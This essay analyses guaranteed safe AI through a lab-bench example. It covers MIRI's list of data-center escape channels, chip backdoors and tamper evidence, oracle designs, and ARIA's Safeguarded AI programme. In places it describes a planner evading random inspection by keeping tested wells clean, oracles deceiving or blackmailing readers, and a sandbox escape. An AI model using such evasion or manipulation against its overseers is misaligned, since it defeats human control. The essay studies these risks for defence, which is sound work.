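A planner trying to avoid detection could keep the tested wells clean if it knew which ones they were, so the laboratory should choose them after the run, using a random number generator that the planner cannot read or predict. The planner could also make its harmful acts rare. If one of 10,000 wells contains something dangerous, 299 random checks have about a 3% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would require testing 9,500 wells.

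## Whether every unmodeled pathway can be found and closed

The main objection to restriction is that the dangerous pathways may be the ones nobody thinks of. An inspection finds only the kind of fault it tests for. The laboratory looks for traces of B because somebody thought of a splash, and it can give the freezer its own circuit only if somebody remembers the freezer. Bird and Layzell, for example, guarded their oscillators against mains hum, but some of the circuits amplified radio signals instead.

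A commenter on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proving a program will never harm anything else is much harder than proving it secure. Engineers can prove that a program never overruns its memory, and the commenter thinks that even proving near-perfect security against attack would not be that difficult. But some sequence of ordinary requests might set off an undiscovered bug in a distant database server, and a proof that excluded this would have to describe every way in which every other system can break. A program that affects nothing would pass, but it would be useless. Software is also the easier case, because engineers can copy a server and reproduce its bug exactly, which they can't do with a human body.

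### Lists and classes

Some restrictions avoid this objection because they don't depend on a list of things that might go wrong. Moving the freezer to its own circuit protects only the freezer, but unplugging the bench and running it from a battery closes the whole class of pathways through the power line. That protects everything on the line, including equipment that nobody remembered.

Lids on the vials stop splashes, but keeping substance B out of the room while substance A is on the bench stops every route by which the two could meet there. This won't work if the experiment requires mixing them cold.

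Omohundro, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, says that he and Tegmark had in mind a DNA synthesizer that makes only the sequences on an approved list, drawn up for example by a biosafety board, rather than one that refuses a list of dangerous sequences. If the approved list omits a harmless sequence, the machine won't make it, which is much better than letting a dangerous one through. However, nobody can make a new sequence until the board has examined it, and the board can still approve fragments that become dangerous when someone joins them.

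A restriction on a whole class of pathways still relies on knowing which pathways the class includes. Unplugging the equipment, for example, does not stop vibration through the floor. To close every pathway between the bench and its surroundings, the laboratory needs a barrier for each way one object can affect another at a distance, and it needs to know that it has identified them all.

### How many carriers physics allows

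MIRI claims that the number of independent channels out of a data center is finite and that inspectors can cover all of them. It calls this a strong claim and invites readers to challenge its list of seven channels. The list leaves out radioactive and gravitational signals because MIRI considers them too slow to carry much data.

Physics gives some support to the claim that every unmodeled pathway can be found and closed. In the discussion under Dickson's essay, Omohundro cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. These theories should hold up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Of the forces they describe, only electromagnetism and gravity reach much beyond an atomic nucleus. Anything else that crosses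 a wall has to be matter, such as air, water, a radioactive particle or a hand. No wall blocks gravity, but the gravitational pull of a 10-kilogram arm on a balance a meter away is less than a ten-billionth of the Earth's.

Another commenter offered to bet that some everyday experience depends on physics that nobody yet understands. A third agreed with Omohundro only that an impossibly powerful computer, given the known laws, would predict the right freezing point for water. The commenter who offered the bet also had a better argument, which is that complete laws don't give anyone a usable model. A person who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not work out the forms that ice takes under pressure. Engineers therefore use approximations that work in one setting, and they overbuild their systems to damp effects they have no good model for. The commenter meant this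 as an argument against formal verification, but it also explains why restriction can work, since a heavy table damps vibrations that nobody has calculated.

The laboratory can thus use physics to work out what might cross a wall, but physics helps much less with what happens inside. Shielding the cabinet doesn't prevent the splash from the snapping arm, because the splash never leaves the cabinet. The laboratory can add inner walls, for example by sealing A and B in separate compartments that open only through a pump, and each wall closes another class of pathways. But any experiment that combines two things has to bring them together somewhere, and there the laboratory must again list what could go wrong.

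MIRI's list is also not purely physical. Its entry for physical access includes a flash drive in someone's pocket, which guards would have to catch. Optical fiber falls under electromagnetic signals, but it is less than a millimeter thick, and a data center's owner could hide it in almost any solid object. Even a complete list of carriers doesn't show how well each one gets through a particular wall. MIRI cites an experiment in which ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimeters of concrete, but its own figure for electrical signals in cooling water is an estimate that nobody has independently verified.

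### What a vague model can cover

The second reply is that a model can be vague and still sound. This works well for a quantity that the modeler knows about but can't predict. But to allow for an unknown pathway, the model would have to leave open every quantity the pathway might affect. The verifier would then reject nearly every plan, as it did when the model allowed any well to gain a few drops of anything.

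Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build sound overapproximations that aren't vacuous, meaning so permissive that they rule nothing out. He adds that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful, because the guarantee depends on assumptions about the site and a monitor can check some of them. On the overapproximations, he asks for a demonstration project, which he says he would love to see even if it meant losing his bet. Another commenter replied that the proposal was less than a year old at the time.

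A vague model is more useful when it describes something behind a barrier. Suppose the laboratory stops modeling the inside of the cabinet and assumes that anything can happen there, including every vial breaking and all of A mixing with all of B. If the contents could release at most 20 kilojoules and the sealed cabinet can withstand 100, no plan can burst it. This bound covers the splash and accidents that nobody has imagined, as long as nobody has put something more energetic in the cabinet.

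But the bound no longer covers the wells, so it protects the technicians and not the experiment. A vaguer model supports weaker claims, which the laboratory can accept for the few outcomes it most wants to prevent. For the rest it needs a detailed model, which may omit something.

### The limit on the AI's capability

The third reply limits the method to AI systems within a certain range of capability. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* starts the range at systems that may be unsafe to deal with directly, because they could exploit human psychology, copy themselves to other computers or carry out research to improve themselves. The range ends below systems that can discover and exploit new physical principles "in silico", or by computation alone, and the method offers no guarantees about those.

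Limiting the approach to systems that can't discover new physics is sensible, because a barrier against every known carrier is complete only if the planner doesn't know of another one. The limit is also a large concession, because people who worry about superintelligent AI worry most about the systems above it. A laboratory would also need to know when a system had crossed the limit, and failing to find new physics in a test doesn't show that a system can't.

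A system can stay below the limit and still act outside the model. The system that escaped its sandbox in July 2026 needed only an undiscovered software flaw. Thompson's algorithm had no physics built in, but it exploited stray effects in the chip because its scores came from the real hardware.

The words "in silico" therefore don't cover a planner that sees the results of its plans on a laboratory bench, because it isn't confined to computation. It could notice that the balance reads slightly differently after certain movements and favor those movements next time, without any theory of why. At one run a minute, it would match Thompson's 250,000 trials in about six months. So a limit on capability needs a matching limit on feedback. The laboratory could tell the planner only whether each run finished, or keep the planner fixed and never train it on the bench's results. Either measure would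 also stop it from learning useful things about the bench.

### Whether this is the machine in the proof

Dickson argues more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs work on symbols, and that any proof about a physical system concerns a simplified and uncertain representation of it. He notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it. He also doubts that anyone could measure a system's starting conditions well enough to support such a proof. For example, Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

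Dickson's examples are Mars, public roads and the human body, which engineers have to take as they find them. His argument is strong there but weaker for a bench that the laboratory builds itself. The bench's model needs 96 volumes and a few temperatures, and a technician can measure them all before a run. Dickson's claims are also mostly about the near term. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues instead that the barriers to specifying correct behavior are fundamental. He reports, as work in progress, a proof that even simplified forms of an AI checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. That is a reason to have a separate, simpler verifier, but it doesn't show whether a bench can be made to match its model.

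The hardest question Dickson raises for a restricted site is how anyone can know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Its wiring might differ from the design, or it might contain a manufacturing defect or a deliberate backdoor. To rule this out, an inspector would need the full specifications and would have to take the machine apart down to its smallest pieces. Giving anyone that much access creates new security problems. Someone who uses an AI system over the internet can't inspect it at all.

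*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes cryptographic authentication, possibly through flexHEG, a plan to attach secure enforcement hardware to AI chips. In a typical scheme, a chip uses a secret key to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can then check that the fingerprint matches the program in the proof. This largely settles whether the verified program is the one running, provided the hardware is trustworthy, which the reply concedes is necessary.

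Tamper evidence covers part of that gap. MIRI suggests chips that erase their keys when someone opens them. It also suggests embedding a device in clear resin full of reflective particles and recording each particle's position, since nobody could open the device and put every particle back. MIRI notes that this reveals tampering after manufacture but not during it. To detect changes made in the factory, inspectors can take samples apart or, if they have a known good specimen, compare X-ray images with it. MIRI's author is unsure whether inspectors or the people hiding something have the advantage.

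Ordinary testing doesn't rule out a backdoor in a chip. If the backdoor opens only when it receives one particular string of 64 bits, a tester who tried a billion random strings a second for a year would have about a 0.2% chance of finding it. A steel post can't hide a backdoor of this kind, so the laboratory doesn't need to know that the post is the very one in the drawing. It only needs to test that the post stands in the right place and withstands the motor's hardest push. Dickson's question therefore matters less when a proof relies on fewer complicated parts. However, a signed fingerprint can't verify physical conditions, such as whether the bench is still bolted down.

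The two sides disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Dickson expects formal verification to help make cars and drones safer and thinks it is worth using on power plant software. He says that claims about rough failure rates would be much more reasonable than claims of certainty. The reply says that its method doesn't promise "100% safety" and that many of the reservations are reasonable. Dickson's last limitation is that any guarantee about a physical system will need intensive, continuous physical inspection. A laboratory that checks its own bench before every run can accept that requirement. His doubt that AI companies would let outsiders inspect their systems so closely is a stronger objection.

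### Answers, designs and medicines

Even if the laboratory closed every other pathway, it would still have to release the result, because the result is the reason for running the bench. A recommendation, design or medicine then affects the world through the people who use it.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied this problem for an Oracle AI, which only answers questions, and found that controlling even such a narrow system poses considerable challenges. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that the box around the AI is perfect. The AI can still affect the world through its answers, for example by deceiving, bribing or blackmailing the people who read them. To be safe, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one possible answer would lead to the AI's release and that the AI knows which one.

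"Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles" proposes two designs. The first, the counterfactual oracle, hides a small random share of the AI's answers from everyone. An automated system later compares the hidden answers with what happened and rewards the AI for their accuracy. The AI gets no reward for its other answers and shuts down before anyone reads them. It therefore gains nothing by influencing readers, and its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

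They tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6 on its own, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. Only a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

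*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses causal diagrams to confirm that this design removes the AI's incentive to influence the real world. But the design leaves the pathway open, so the prediction of 6 still changed the company's profit even though the oracle had no incentive to change it. The shaking frame was the same kind of problem, since the planner had no incentive to spill anything either.

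The design also suits only questions that a machine can score without anyone reading the answer. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, the experimenters have to arrange for someone to test the treatment even when the answer is hidden.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. This applies the approved list to messages. The list has to stay short because answers that are safe one at a time can be dangerous together. If people trust messages of at most five bits, they can't safely get a ten-bit answer by asking two oracles for half each, unless they can check the first half before running the second.

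One commenter on the reply to Dickson suggests treating people as secure against manipulation by any message shorter than N bits. The commenter says good values for N are unknown, but people could use the first few bits to find higher safe values. Even if a safe N were known, the length of a message doesn't measure the consequences of acting on it. Choosing one of 32 candidate drugs takes only five bits, but the consequences are those of giving people the drug.

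A newer line of work tries to build a predictor that has no goals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose one called Scientist AI, but concede in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a system's answers affect the world through its users' decisions. An AI that maximized its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. Several different predictions may also each come true if announced. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail and a prediction that it will survive could both be correct, depending on which one the depositors hear.

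Two papers propose ways to take that choice away from the predictor, which is an improvement. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a separate component picks among such predictions by explicit rules that people can audit. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), the oracle reports a set of values instead of picking one. Neither approach stops the depositors from reacting, and the second paper argues that nobody should want to stop them, since people consult an oracle to be influenced by it.

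A prediction can change people's behavior in a way that makes it come true, even with no skill or intention behind it. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people repeatedly played a game while an AI, following a fixed policy, predicted whether they would take one box or two. When it always predicted two boxes, players changed their behavior and the predictions became significantly more accurate. When it always predicted one, accuracy stayed about the same. This was a laboratory game, and the effect appeared in only one direction.

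Products can also act through biology, which is hard to model. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a product's biological effects would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that scientists don't yet know what much human RNA does. Tegmark and Omohundro's approved list avoids this problem for known sequences, but not for a new medicine, which nobody has examined.

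### Which tasks keep the output narrow

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the method doesn't suit every task. It recommends domains that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as power grids, supply chains and research processes. It rules out chatbots and expresses doubt about anything that depends on what particular people do. Large groups are easier to predict. An electricity company can predict the demand of a million households quite closely, even though it can't predict when any one of them will boil a kettle.

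A useful test from Armstrong and O'Rourke is whether the best answer would stay the same if nobody heard it. A liquid's boiling point would stay the same, but the best stock tip might not, because the tip itself can move the price.

| Output | What carries its effects | How narrow the pathway is |
|---|---|---|
| A measured boiling point | People who use the number | Narrow, because another laboratory can check it and the answer doesn't depend on who knows it |
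| A switching schedule for a power grid | Equipment and the combined demand of many customers | Fairly narrow, because engineers can model both and see errors quickly |
| A choice among 32 approved compounds | Whoever uses the compound | As narrow as the approval was careful |
| A new medicine | Patients' bodies and doctors' decisions | Wide, and some effects may take years to appear |
| Advice or conversation | Whatever the reader does next | Wide, and hard even to specify |

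The laboratory's bench could produce any of these except perhaps the schedule. If it makes a new medicine, its restrictions can support a proof that no well overfilled and that A and B never came into contact at warm temperatures. That proof would not show that the medicine is safe to take. The laboratory would have to test that as drug companies do now, by giving the medicine to a few volunteers before giving it to many people.

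## What restriction costs and how much assurance it buys

With every restriction on the bench, the laboratory loses money, time, or the ability to do some task, and a small loss of one can come with a large loss of another. For example, a five-dollar resistor that caps the arm's force may double the length of every run.

### Tasks the system can no longer do

The bench's three commands can't stir a well or tilt the plate. If an experiment needs either, the laboratory has to add a command and repeat its tests. The good plans that a restriction rules out are harder to notice, which was Thompson's complaint about design rules for circuits.

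The problem affects electricity grids. According to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025), grid operators must ensure reliability, so they assume the worst about new equipment such as solar panels and batteries. They may not be able to check every manufacturer's control software, and manufacturers may not want to share it. A safety filter between the software and the equipment, which changes only unsafe commands, would let an operator accept a controller without inspecting it. Operators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia are considering such filters, but nobody knows how much they would limit the services the equipment can provide.

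One such service is frequency support. When a power station fails, the grid's frequency drops, and batteries can help by quickly supplying extra power. A filter that limits a battery's output to protect the local voltage might reduce that extra power when the grid needs it.

*Safeguarding Intelligent Power Dispatch* (2026) describes a filter for a microgrid, a small local network of generators, storage and users. The filter changes a command only as much as safety requires. It uses a model built from measurements where each device connects, so it doesn't require details of how the equipment works inside. In simulations with severe swings in renewable power, the network's voltage stayed within its limits, and the supercapacitor, a fast-acting energy store, neither overcharged nor ran too low. These results are encouraging, but a simulation can't show the effects of anything its designers left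 out.

### Money and upkeep

MIRI estimates that shielding a data center would cost 0.1% to 0.5% as much as the racks, a small share because eight racks cost about $30 million. Spending the same $35,000 to $150,000 on parts to shield a $200,000 laboratory bench would add 18% to 75% to its price. A smaller enclosure would cost less, but the price of shielding depends mostly on the enclosure's size and openings, and hardly at all on the value of its contents.

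Upkeep can cost as much as the equipment. Suppose a technician spends half an hour each working day checking the door seal, thermometer and interlock. Over 250 working days a year, that comes to 125 hours, which costs $7,500 at $60 an hour, or $75,000 over ten years. Skipping the checks would raise the failure rates in the laboratory's risk bound.

Verified software has also taken a lot of work. The seL4 team spent about nine times as long proving its kernel correct as designing and writing it. AI may reduce that work. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. Off-the-shelf language models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. She also describes a team that used general-purpose AI to translate zlib,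 a widely used compression library, into a proof language and prove that decompressing a file always returns the original data.

Ammann warns that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system is still hard. Cheaper proofs also don't reduce the price of fences, filters and inspections. If AI made proofs nearly free, a laboratory would spend almost all of its safety budget on the physical site and on working out what to prove about it.

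### Delay, and the case of the fenced robot

The bench's controller waits five seconds after each move so that the frame stops swaying. If a move also takes five seconds, the pause doubles the time. Filling 96 wells, with three strokes per well and one move per stroke, takes 288 moves, or 48 minutes instead of 24. The delay matters little to a laboratory that runs one plate a day, but one that runs the bench around the clock would need a second bench to maintain the same output.

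Factories face a similar choice when they decide whether to fence a robot. A collaborative robot works beside people without a fence, and its speed and force are limited so that touching someone should not injure them. A fenced robot can move much faster, but it has to stop whenever someone enters the fenced area.

Suppose a robot carries each part one meter and returns for the next, and gripping and releasing a part takes a total of three seconds. Behind a fence, at 2 meters per second, a cycle takes four seconds, so the robot moves 900 parts an hour. Without the fence, at a collaborative speed of 0.5 meters per second, a cycle takes seven seconds and the robot moves about 514. If each visit inside the fence stops the robot for two minutes, the fenced robot still moves more parts unless people go in more than about 13 times an hour. If gripping and releasing take ten seconds, travel is a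 smaller share of the cycle, and the break-even point falls to about six visits an hour.

The delay that a restriction causes depends on how often people need to get past it. A fence suits a robot that runs unattended for hours, while a speed limit is better for one that a worker keeps reloading. The figures are made up, and a real comparison would also have to count floor space, breakdowns and the cost of the fence.

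The two robots also rely on different environment assumptions. The robot in a cell is safe whatever it does, as long as no one is inside, but the collaborative robot is safe only if contact is harmless. A slow arm hits gently but can still pierce a hand if it is holding a needle, so if a planner can choose the tool, the laboratory has to restrict the tools as well as the speed.

### Model the pathway, assume the worst, or remove it

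Once a laboratory has found a pathway, it can describe it in the world model, have the model assume its worst possible effect, or physically remove it. Heat from the arm shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a full plate starts at 5 degrees and must stay below 15, and the arm's power supply delivers at most 20 watts.

In the worst case, all of that energy ends up in the plate. A five-second move delivers 100 joules and warms the liquid by about 1.26 degrees, so the verifier can approve only seven moves, too few to fill a row of 12 wells. The laboratory could measure the warming instead. If no move warms the plate by more than 0.02 degrees, and the laboratory doubles that figure for safety, the verifier can approve about 250 moves. The laboratory could also fit a cooler that removes heat from the plate faster than the arm's supply could add it.

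| Choice | Moves the verifier can approve | What the laboratory pays | What the proof relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that all the energy heats the plate | 7 | Nearly all of the bench's capacity | The power supply's limit |
| Measure the warming and model it | About 250 | Days of measurement, repeated whenever the layout changes | Measurements that cover every permitted move |
| Cool the plate faster than the arm can heat it | No limit from the arm's heat | A larger cooler and its upkeep | The cooler working |

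Measuring is enough for two strokes per well, which take 192 moves. For three strokes, the laboratory needs either the cooler or a pause to let the plate cool. The cooler adds pathways, since its fan shakes the bench and its motor drains the battery.

Relying on measurement is the option most vulnerable to a clever planner, which may find a motion that nobody measured unless the laboratory restricts it to the tested commands. The worst-case figure holds for any motion.

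Other pathways need different treatment. Lids are the cheapest way to contain splashes, and a measured range works for the pump. A grid operator can't remove the weather, so it must model the weather and keep enough reserve to cover forecast errors.

### Where the next dollar should go

The earlier calculation of the bench's total risk used the same failure rate for all five restrictions, but their rates probably differ in practice. The next table gives them different rates. All the numbers are illustrative, and they give a total risk of 0.002421, or about one run in 413.

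| Source of failure (illustrative) | Probability per run | Total risk if this figure alone falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Lids held on by friction | 2 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 1,610 |
| Enclosure | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 465 |
| Interlock on the pump for reagent B | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 429 |
| Motor stronger than believed | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 415 |
| Controller hardware and software | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 415 |
| The verifier's own bound | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 413 |

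Even if everything else in the table were perfect, the lids would keep the bound at one in 500. Screw-on lids cost a few dollars and would improve the laboratory's assurance far more than a better theorem prover would.

Spending on the weakest restriction first is a good rule, but price matters too. If better lids cost $50,000 and a new door seal cost $500, the seal would remove about 15 times as much risk per dollar, so the laboratory should buy it first. It would still have to pay for the lids eventually, because nothing else can bring the bound below one in 500.

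Whether the bench is worth running depends on what a failure costs. Suppose each run earns $500 and a failure costs $1 million. At one failure in 413 runs, the expected loss could be as high as $2,421 a run. Cutting the lids' failure rate tenfold lowers this to $621, and also doing so for the enclosure lowers it to $351, which is less than a run earns. Because the bound is pessimistic, the bench might have been profitable with fewer improvements, but the laboratory couldn't have shown that from the proof.

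The table also omits pathways that nobody has listed. If these had a one in a thousand chance of causing harm, they would account for about three quarters of the risk remaining after the laboratory improved the lids and the enclosure. The laboratory would then do better to pay someone to look for them, or to close a whole class of them by running the bench from a battery, than to keep improving the interlock. Nobody can measure the chance of harm from unlisted pathways, so the laboratory has to judge when to stop improving the interlock and turn to them.

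### Whether anything useful remains

One critic of guaranteed safe AI asked for interesting cases in which engineers cannot check an AI's output with their usual tools, such as software analysis or the calculations behind a bridge, but could check it with a purpose-built world model. The critic thought that even a world model people could read every part of would have to be smarter than GPT-3, a language model from 2020, or have very different abilities, to be useful for this.

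A defender replied that the model only has to be detailed in one narrow area. With a detailed model of the human body, for example, one might prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, and so check the work of an AI that designs drugs, even if the AI knew many things that the model left out. Such a proof would be interesting, but nobody has such a model, and the body is among the hardest things to model.

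Restriction makes the critic's question harder to answer, because if engineers simplify a bench until 96 volumes and a few temperatures describe it, they can check plans for it with a spreadsheet.

Finding a good plan may still take an AI, even if a spreadsheet can check it. The benefit of using the AI is then the difference in value between its best plan and the best one that trusted software or a person could have found. For filling 24 wells, the difference is probably tiny. For deciding when to charge thousands of batteries under an uncertain forecast, it could be large.

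Power grids are the strongest example among the domains that defenders recommend. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out that grid operators already work to explicit rules: supply must equal demand, power flows must stay within line limits, and the system must survive specified failures. Operators also have sensors, alarms and automatic protection. Much of the specification therefore already exists, which is rare in other domains. The methods used on the bench still suit a grid poorly, because operators cannot isolate it from the weather or its customers.

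*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the approach, also argues that developers can reuse a world model and a specification across AI systems, which spreads out the work of verification and makes it less tempting to skip the safety work. It adds that many narrow applications could together cover a lot, even though each covers little.

Reusing a design spreads the cost of the proof over many sites, but does much less to reduce the cost of securing each site. If a verified bench design costs $2 million and is used for 1,000 benches, it costs $2,000 per bench. But each bench has its own door seal and bolts that can come loose, so each still needs the $7,500 a year of checks. Reusing the model of the bench with a new AI system is also risky, because a model that was good enough for last year's planner may not be good enough for a stronger one.

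### What Dalrymple expected it to cost

In the 2024 Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Dalrymple thought the biggest cost to an AI company would be changing its business model. Instead of offering one product on the web, it would need new interfaces, new institutions and several layers of verification. He expected the AI's initial training to change little. Later training might become cheaper, because a verifier, unlike human judges, can give an AI as much feedback as the available computing power allows.

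He acknowledged that the method could not produce "drop-in remote workers", and he thought only a minority of economically valuable work could be defined precisely enough, or would be worth defining. At one point he used 15% of the economy as an illustration. His example of work the method could do was balancing Britain's electricity grid, which he said cost around £3bn a year, up from about half a billion ten years earlier. He hoped that each application of this kind would be worth about £1bn a year. For grid balancing, that would mean cutting the bill by about a third, which is a lot to expect from better scheduling.

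His case depended on the alternative. AI companies had said that they would stop if their systems became too dangerous and they couldn't make them safe. A verified system that does 15% of the work is a gain over stopping, but an 85% loss compared with releasing the AI anyway, at least for a company that doesn't bear the consequences of the accidents.

### ARIA's programme as a test

The Safeguarded AI programme was meant to answer some of these questions by experiment. The plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) was to end by demonstrating, in at least one narrow field, an AI system that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. Full deployment in that field would have to be worth billions of pounds. One strand would train a controller with proven safety bounds and compare it in simulation with controllers that lacked them. Another would persuade an organization to run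 a safeguarded system in production. Dalrymple also estimated that countries might agree to keep to this path if it took less than 15 years and gave them more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. The estimate comes from a simplified game-theoretic model, not from data.

The comparison with uncertified controllers would have directly measured what is lost by requiring assurance, but ARIA cancelled the £18m award that would have funded the machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win, because he had come to expect ordinary AI development to supply many of the capabilities soon. Vilkinsons, whose company HASH leads one of the projects, adds in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the programme no longer considers specially trained AI a prerequisite for using its mathematical tools.

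ARIA will not go ahead with the planned second round of funding for physical applications, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, though existing projects will run to their scheduled end. ARIA's reason is that rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. This undermines much of the argument Dalrymple made on the podcast, because a safeguarded system now has to compete with AI that anyone can use.

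Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the new plan of May 2026, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme moved the £18m to its general toolkit and now puts cybersecurity first. ARIA is spending £22m on eight cybersecurity projects. Further teams can apply for £2.5m to £3.5m each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build.

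These projects may produce good evidence about verified software but will produce little about restricting a physical site. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration does connect the two. It was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet. A dedicated wire is a physical restriction, and the operators gave it up, presumably because the internet was cheaper and more convenient. The firewall would be intended to restore some of that separation in software.

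The programme's original applications have so far produced only groundwork. The University of Oxford (2025) announced a project to give quantitative guarantees for AI that manages business processes. HASH's team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with industrial partners. ARIA has not reported any measured savings, improvement in deliveries or comparison with an uncertified system. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA still says that the programme's success will depend on showing that its gatekeeper works in a safety-critical domain.

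ARIA dropped the comparison before anyone ran it, so it does not count as a failed experiment. The programme's designers expected skeptics to say that nobody would use verified systems while ordinary AI was available, and they cannot yet answer that objection. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. She leaves open whether progress will justify another call for applications in 2027, when the programme ends.
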